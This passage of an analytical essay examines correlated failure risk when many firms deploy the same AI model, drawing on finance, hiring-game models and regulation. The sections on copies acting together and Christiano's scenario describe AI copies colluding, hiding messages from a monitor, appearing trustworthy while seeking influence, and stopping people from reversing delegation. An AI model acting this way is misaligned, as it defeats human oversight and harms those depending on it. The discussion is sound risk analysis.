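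An attack can also weaken the protections that normally limit the harm. Nagaraj and Lee simulated attacks that made harmful actions more likely, harder to detect and wider in their effects, all at once. Attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but caused 98% of the worst 1%. The true expected loss was 2.1 times what an analyst would get by multiplying the three averages. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in practice.

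Attackers also have costs, and a widely shared model may be the best-defended target. Suppose an attack on one firm costs $200,000 and brings in $1 million, while an attack on a shared model costs $50 million, including the likely punishment, and brings in $1 million from each firm that uses it. A criminal who can mount only one attack would make more by targeting a single firm unless at least 51 firms share the model. If stronger security doubles the cost of attacking the model, that number rises to 101. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this threshold result.

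They add that costs deter some attackers much more than others. A thief may prefer easy targets, but a government that wants to disrupt a rival's economy may care little about the expense. The worst attacks would then come from those least deterred by cost, and a long record of small, profit-driven attacks would be a poor basis for predicting them. This is a sound reason not to extrapolate from past losses, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a large attack is.

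Mortgage issuers also exploited weaknesses before 2008, since they could design pools to suit the rating agencies' models. Defenders of an AI model can search for bad inputs before attackers do, then use one correction to protect every copy the developer runs. But they have to find every input that matters, because an attacker needs only one.

### Copies that act together

The errors discussed so far are unintentional, but copies of an AI model that pursued goals could coordinate. One might move money while another altered the records. Their actions would have little in common, so measuring how often their errors match would not reveal the coordination. The copies might also behave well, with no measurable error correlation, until an opportunity came.

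Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. Their best real-world example is the simple pricing software that German petrol stations began adopting widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Researchers concluded that the algorithms had probably learned to keep prices high, which can happen without their developers intending to collude.

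Collusion would be particularly damaging to safety methods in which one AI system checks another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time in passing hidden messages to another model without an equally capable monitor noticing. The experimenters had told it to do this, so the result is evidence of ability rather than inclination. The researcher Eric Drexler has argued that developers can easily prevent collusion by giving systems different designs, training data and objectives and by restricting their communication. This remedy is hardest to apply to copies of one model, which share a design and training. Copies might not need to communicate to collude, since each could expect the others to make the same choice in the same situation.

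### Christiano's "correlated automation failure"

The second half of *What failure looks like* combines deliberate action with shared failure. Christiano's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence will also score well, because doing good work is a way to gain influence.
2. Tests may not remove such systems, since one that wants influence has a reason to look trustworthy.
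3. Companies, governments and armies gradually hand more of their work to AI. Some systems fail badly, but people deal with the small failures, and so may never get a medium-sized warning.
4. Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Systems that want influence then have less reason to cooperate, because they may gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe.
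5. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. Their failures put other systems in conditions unlike their training, and those fail too.

In this story, some systems fail because conditions are unfamiliar, and others stop cooperating because cooperation no longer serves their goals. Only the first cause resembles a fall in house prices, and it could lead to disaster even if no AI system had goals.

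A shared AI error could also impair the means of recovery. In 2008, central banks could still lend to failing banks because falling house prices did not impair their ability to create money. After a widespread AI failure, the tools for finding the fault, running emergency services and replacing the broken systems might depend on the same models. Dung and Mai's warning about protections that fail for the same reasons would then apply to recovery as well.

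Christiano expected that people would also have to automate the "immune systems" that detect and suppress misbehaving AI, since unaided humans would be too easy to outwit. Those systems might then seek influence themselves. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. If people later wanted to reverse this, they would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them.

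### Would they fail together?

In the comments on Christiano's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another. He noted that the world might be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai replied that such failures can happen without much coordination, as in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves during the same breakdown of order. Ngo thought that coordination would be difficult for AI systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for those as powerful as countries. He later became more sceptical because the essay doesn't specify what the failing systems do or which shocks would be too large to recover from.

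The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Economists have long studied agents whose interests differ from their employers', and they haven't found that cleverer agents are generally worse for those employers. Hanson suggested, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch would probably not be better off with stupid advisers. Economists' models often assume perfectly rational agents, yet they predict only modest losses.

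Hanson himself lists hidden actions and easy coordination among the things that make agents harder to manage, and copies of one model could present both problems. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined his objection in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*. They found that economists' models rarely consider agents more intelligent than their employers, and that small changes in assumptions can alter the results. They still thought that extending these models could help estimate how much wealth and influence AI agents might accumulate. The existing research therefore gives little support to Christiano's scenario, but doesn't rule it out.

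Christiano's scenario describes what failure would look like if it happened. He didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, and he wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would avoid a catastrophe. Vaid's finding that agents copy their teammates' cheating supports the idea that misbehaviour can spread, but those agents were cutting corners on tasks rather than seeking power.

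Hammond and colleagues make a narrower claim that doesn't depend on such motives. Because leading models are expensive to build, many agents will probably run on a few similar ones and share their faults, security weaknesses and biases. An agent that does well when tested alone may fail among other agents that are adapting, and feedback between them may make minor problems grow. They wrote in early 2025 that most of the dangers they described had not yet appeared. Later measurements confirmed that models share many errors, but there is still no comparable evidence on whether those errors would build up across an economy faster than people could correct them.

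## Why deployers choose the same model and what would reduce the shared risk

Many firms end up with the same AI model because each chooses the best one it can find. The choice improves that firm's decisions but makes it more likely that many firms will fail together, and other firms bear most of that added risk. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that such choices can leave every firm worse off even if conditions never change.

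### A hiring game

In their model, firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of other evaluators', or buy a ranking from a more accurate algorithm that gives every buyer the same list.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. One applicant is strong and the other two are equally weak. A human evaluator ranks the strong applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. For the algorithm, the figures are 70%, 15% and 15%.

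If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two on its list and miss the strong applicant 15% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the first firm hires the strong applicant 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm has a 70% chance of doing so: 60% that its evaluator ranks the strong applicant first, plus 10% that it ranks them just behind the weak applicant who has already gone. Together the firms miss the strong applicant only 12% of the time. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant:

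| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whether or not its rival uses it, so both adopt it, and each has a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. Together, they would do best if only one used it. A much better algorithm would remove the problem. If it ranked the strong applicant last only 10% of the time, two firms sharing it would do better than two firms using their own evaluators.

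Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, with two firms, some algorithm can produce this result no matter how accurate the human evaluators are, if two conditions hold. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. A firm that hires second then gains from using its own ranking instead of copying its rival's. The other is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is more likely to leave a good applicant behind.

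In the proof, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator if the algorithm is no more accurate, and prefers the algorithm if it is nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either. If it uses its own evaluator at that accuracy, then by the second condition it would do better if the rival gave up the algorithm too. The same is true for the rival, so both firms would do better with human evaluators than with the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, both firms choose it, even though both would still do better with human evaluators.

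A firm doesn't always do better by using a different ranking from its rival's. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in an example with 15 applicants, a firm did better by using its rival's ranking than by using a separate one of equal accuracy.

### How much firms lose

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three firms and four applicants, the average hire was worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with separate evaluators, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another case, where errors followed a bell curve, the firms lost about 4%.

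Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses its advice selfishly, the firms together still get at least half the value they could get under the best possible arrangement. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice.

The argument compares the applicants hired under selfish choice with those hired in the best arrangement. If at least half the value of the best arrangement comes from applicants whom other firms hire under selfish choice, the firms already get at least that half. Otherwise, more than half the value would still be available to firms that switched to the advice they use in the best arrangement. No firm gains by switching, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

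The three researchers conclude that monoculture is "not that bad". A guarantee of half still permits a large loss, though the examples suggest that typical losses are much smaller. The proof also assumes that each source is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens if the advice is systematically biased, and disappears if the bias is large enough. This matters for AI because a shared model may consistently undervalue the same kind of applicant.

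Firms can also recover some of the loss without giving up the algorithm. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies firms that can interview only a limited number of people. In that study, total value rises greatly when firms take their rivals into account instead of simply following the algorithm's recommendations. For example, a firm might interview people further down the list whom its rivals are likely to overlook.

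### Banks that diversify in the same way

Banks can become alike by diversifying. Suppose each of two assets independently has a 1% chance of losing 50% of its value, a 9% chance of losing 30%, and a 90% chance of losing nothing. A bank fails if its holdings lose more than 20% of their value. If one bank holds only the first asset and another only the second, each fails 10% of the time, and both fail together 1% of the time.

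If each bank instead puts half its money in each asset, it survives a 30% loss on one of them. It fails only if either asset loses 50% or both lose 30%, which happens 2.8% of the time. The two banks now hold the same portfolio, so if one fails, so does the other. Each bank is much safer, but a joint failure is nearly three times as likely. Diversification is still better for society unless a joint failure costs more than ten times as much as a single one.

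Wagner (2010) proved a general version of this result in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*. When joint failures carry extra costs, full diversification is no longer best for society, and the best amount can be very low. Nicholas Beale and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2011 and argued that regulators should encourage banks to diversify differently from one another.

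The same problem affects firms that buy AI. A firm that splits its work evenly among four models protects itself against a fault in any one of them. If every firm uses the same four, a fault in one disrupts a quarter of every firm's work. If each firm instead uses only one of the four, with a quarter of the firms on each, the fault disrupts all the work at a quarter of the firms. The total amount of disrupted work is the same, so the better arrangement depends on whether a firm can cope with losing a quarter of its work.

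### Several model families

Suppose an operator divides a large fleet equally among k models from different families. Two copies picked at random run on the same model with probability 1/k. If errors have correlation ρ_within for copies of one model and ρ_between for copies of different models, the average correlation is

ρ_within/k + ρ_between(1 − 1/k) = ρ_between + (ρ_within − ρ_between)/k.

The effective number can't exceed one divided by this average. The table uses the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, 0.68 within models and 0.40 between them:

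| Model families | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 2.5 |

Adding a second model family provides more than a third of the possible gain. Going from one family to four reduces the standard deviation of the fleet's average error by only 17%, because most of the correlation is shared across families. Begin and colleagues calculate that ten agents on mixed models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents, but they use a correlation of 0.40 for every pair. If five agents ran on each of two models, the same measurements would imply about 1.7.

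The benefit is larger for faults that only one model has, such as a bad update. ρ_between is close to zero for these faults, and dividing the fleet among four families limits the damage from any one of them to a quarter of the copies. The operator will encounter such faults about four times as often, so the average damage stays the same while the worst case improves.

An operator has to test, secure and maintain every model it adds, and the harm from a weaker model's lower accuracy can outweigh the benefit of its independence. Begin and colleagues recommend that prediction markets monitor their effective number of traders and consider requiring traders to disclose which models they use. Disclosure would help in other industries too, since firms can't avoid their rivals' models without knowing which models those are.

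### Releasing updates in stages

A developer can update a few copies of a model and check their work before updating the rest. This is most useful when errors take time to appear. Suppose an update raises a model's error rate from 1% to 2%, and auditors find each error 30 days after it happens. If all 10,000 copies receive the update at once and each handles one case a day, they make 3,000 extra errors before the first audit results arrive.

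If only 100 copies receive it, they need nine days to handle the 900 cases required to detect such a change. The results are complete after 39 days, by which time the copies have made about 39 extra errors. If auditors could find errors immediately, staging would prevent almost no extra errors, because the full fleet would handle the same 900 cases in about two hours.

However, the other 9,900 copies wait almost six weeks for the update, which could be dangerous if it fixes a security flaw. A small trial also tests the new version only in current conditions, and the people judging it may miss a problem, as users did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

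Firms that rent a model may be unable to phase in its updates. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to the guidance, providers may change the underlying model without adequate notice, and returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible. Some large banks now require notice of changes in their contracts and check vendors' release notes for new AI features.

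### Limits on one model's share

A firm or regulator could limit how much of a critical function any one model may run, just as bank regulators limit how much a bank may lend to one borrower.

Suppose each of two models has an independent 1% chance a year of a fault that stops it working. A bank that checks all its payments with one model has a 1% chance of losing every check. If it divides the work equally between the two, it has about a 2% chance of losing half the checks and a 0.01% chance of losing all of them. The average number of checks lost is the same, so dividing the work is worthwhile only if losing all the checks is more than twice as bad as losing half. That is plausible for payments, because the remaining half might be enough to cover the largest transfers.

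The limit forces some work onto the second-best model, and the two models may still share risks because both could depend on the same cloud service or data supplier. The FSB notes that cloud providers, hardware makers and model developers are often highly concentrated and sometimes belong to the same company. It advises financial institutions to record which AI providers they depend on, but sets no numerical limit.

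### People in reserve

The FSB also advises institutions to plan for losing an AI provider, either by arranging an alternative or by keeping the ability to do the work manually. An alternative provider may be cheaper than permanent staff, but it may not have enough computing capacity if thousands of firms switch to it on the same day.

A human reserve only needs to be large enough to handle the cases that can't wait, such as approval for urgent surgery. If a model that processes 10,000 insurance claims a day is out of service for five days, a staff who can handle 1,000 a day will leave 45,000 claims waiting, but the operator can clear that backlog quickly by running extra copies of the model once it returns.

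Staff who never decide claims will lose the skill. The insurer could prevent this by sending them 2% of ordinary claims, or 200 a day, without showing them the model's answers, which they might otherwise simply accept (automation bias). Their decisions would also provide an independent check on the model. If those decisions were accurate, the insurer could use them to detect a rise in the model's error rate from 1% to 2% in less than five days. The insurer has to pay these staff even in years when nothing goes wrong, so its costs will be higher than those of rivals that keep no reserve staff.

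### Stress tests with a common shock

In a bank stress test, a regulator describes a bad scenario, such as a recession with a large fall in house prices, and banks calculate what they would lose. Because every bank uses the same scenario, the regulator can add up the losses and see which banks would fail together. In Vasicek's model, this means fixing the common factor at a bad value, so no one has to estimate the correlation.

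A regulator could test for shared errors by giving many firms' AI systems the same difficult cases in the same week. For example, it might write 2,000 loan applications in an unfamiliar format, settle the right decisions in advance, and require every lender to process them. The results would show how much each lender's error rate rises and whether the lenders wrongly reject the same applications.

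The regulator would need to test complete systems, including each lender's instructions and human checks, since these could correct a model's mistakes or add new ones. It would also need to know how many decisions each system makes to estimate the total harm. The test cases would have to stay secret, because the test would be useless if a developer trained its model on them.

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI stress tests. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, and that it criticized the regulators for a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected that description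 on the Bank's behalf. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank was already testing AI risks through scenario analysis and simulations.

Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Bank is working with other countries on ways to simulate when AI trading agents might herd. That work could provide some of the missing evidence on herding under stress, but simulating trading wouldn't show whether lenders' models reject the same borrowers.

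The FSB recommends joint scenario tests between financial institutions and their AI providers. It also describes a British scenario library, shared by industry and regulators, which added AI scenarios in 2026. In one of these scenarios, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts, then steals data and makes unauthorized payments. This tests a firm's defences against an attacker using AI, but a test of shared errors would start with a fault in a model that many firms use.

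### A prescribed correlation

Banks that use their own risk models to calculate capital have an incentive to choose a low correlation, because they can then hold less capital. International rules remove that choice. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that banks estimate how often their borrowers default, while supervisors set the correlation and the level of safety. For home mortgages, the required capital as a share of the loan is

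L × [N( (N⁻¹(p) + √R·N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − p].

Here p is the probability of default, L is the fraction of the loan lost in a default, and R is the correlation between hidden scores, which the rules set at 0.15. The expression beginning with N is Vasicek's default rate in the worst year out of 1,000. Subtracting p removes the defaults expected in an average year, which banks should cover through interest and reserves.

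If p is 2% and L is 25%, then 17.6% of the loans default in that worst year, and the bank must hold capital equal to 3.9% of its loans. A bank that could use its own estimate of 0.05 for R would hold only 1.5%.

The committee derived the correlation of 0.15 by looking for one value that would reproduce large banks' own capital calculations and one that would reproduce the yearly variation in supervisors' loss records. The figure therefore depended partly on the models that the rule was meant to restrain, and on data from before house prices fell. The committee chose a high safety level partly to allow for errors in the estimates. The rule applied to mortgages that banks owned directly, and did not correct the ratings of mortgage CDOs.

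An AI rule could require deployers to measure their own error rates and let a regulator set the correlation between errors, R. With a 2% error rate and an R of 0.15, the operator of 10,000 copies would have to prepare for about 1,760 errors on the worst day in 1,000. If the operator could choose an R of 0.05, it would have to prepare for only about 810. It might set aside money for losses that money can repair, and keep staff or backup systems for the others.

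No one has AI loss records comparable to those for mortgages, and correlations measured on test questions don't apply directly to a fleet, so the prescribed number would be largely a guess. A cautious guess might still be better than letting firms assume that their models' errors are independent.

A regulator would also have to decide whether to reward firms for using different models. Under the Basel formula, the capital a bank must hold against a loan doesn't depend on what else the bank owns, so the bank can't reduce it by diversifying or by claiming to be diversified. If an AI rule worked this way, firms would have no financial reason to mix models, but if it gave a discount for mixing them, firms might add a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first.

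One solution is to require more capital for the exposures most likely to fail together. The current version of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* multiplies the correlation in its capital formula by 1.25 for loans to financial institutions with at least $100 billion in assets, and to unregulated ones of any size. An AI rule could similarly set a higher correlation for the most widely used models. Each firm would then pay for some of the risk its choice creates for others, which the firms in the hiring game ignore.

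### What regulators have proposed

In 2025 and 2026, regulators mostly monitored shared AI risk and issued guidance on it. In October 2025 the FSB published a report on how authorities could track AI use and firms' reliance on a small number of providers (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB issues fourth AI report*, 2025). A regulator would need this information before it could limit a model's market share or charge more for popular models.

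In draft guidance from June 2026, the FSB warns that shared models, data or infrastructure can lead to correlated behaviour that worsens market stress. The guidance contains 12 practices for financial institutions. They aren't binding, and the FSB says they aren't meant to become an international standard or influence firms' choice of technology.

Cecchetti and colleagues proposed stronger measures in their December 2025 report, including adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, improving circuit breakers (rules that halt trading after sharp price movements), and labelling financial products that use AI. They also proposed making AI providers and users bear an appropriate share of the risk, which would give them a reason to consider the harm their choices cause others. They said all these measures needed further analysis.

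Some authorities can supervise important technology suppliers directly. Britain has a regime for "critical third parties", companies whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England says it will monitor how well the regime reduces that risk. Direct supervision could reveal a dependence that no single customer can see. The FSB instead advises each institution to manage its own exposure to concentration, so every bank could follow the advice and still choose the same backup provider.
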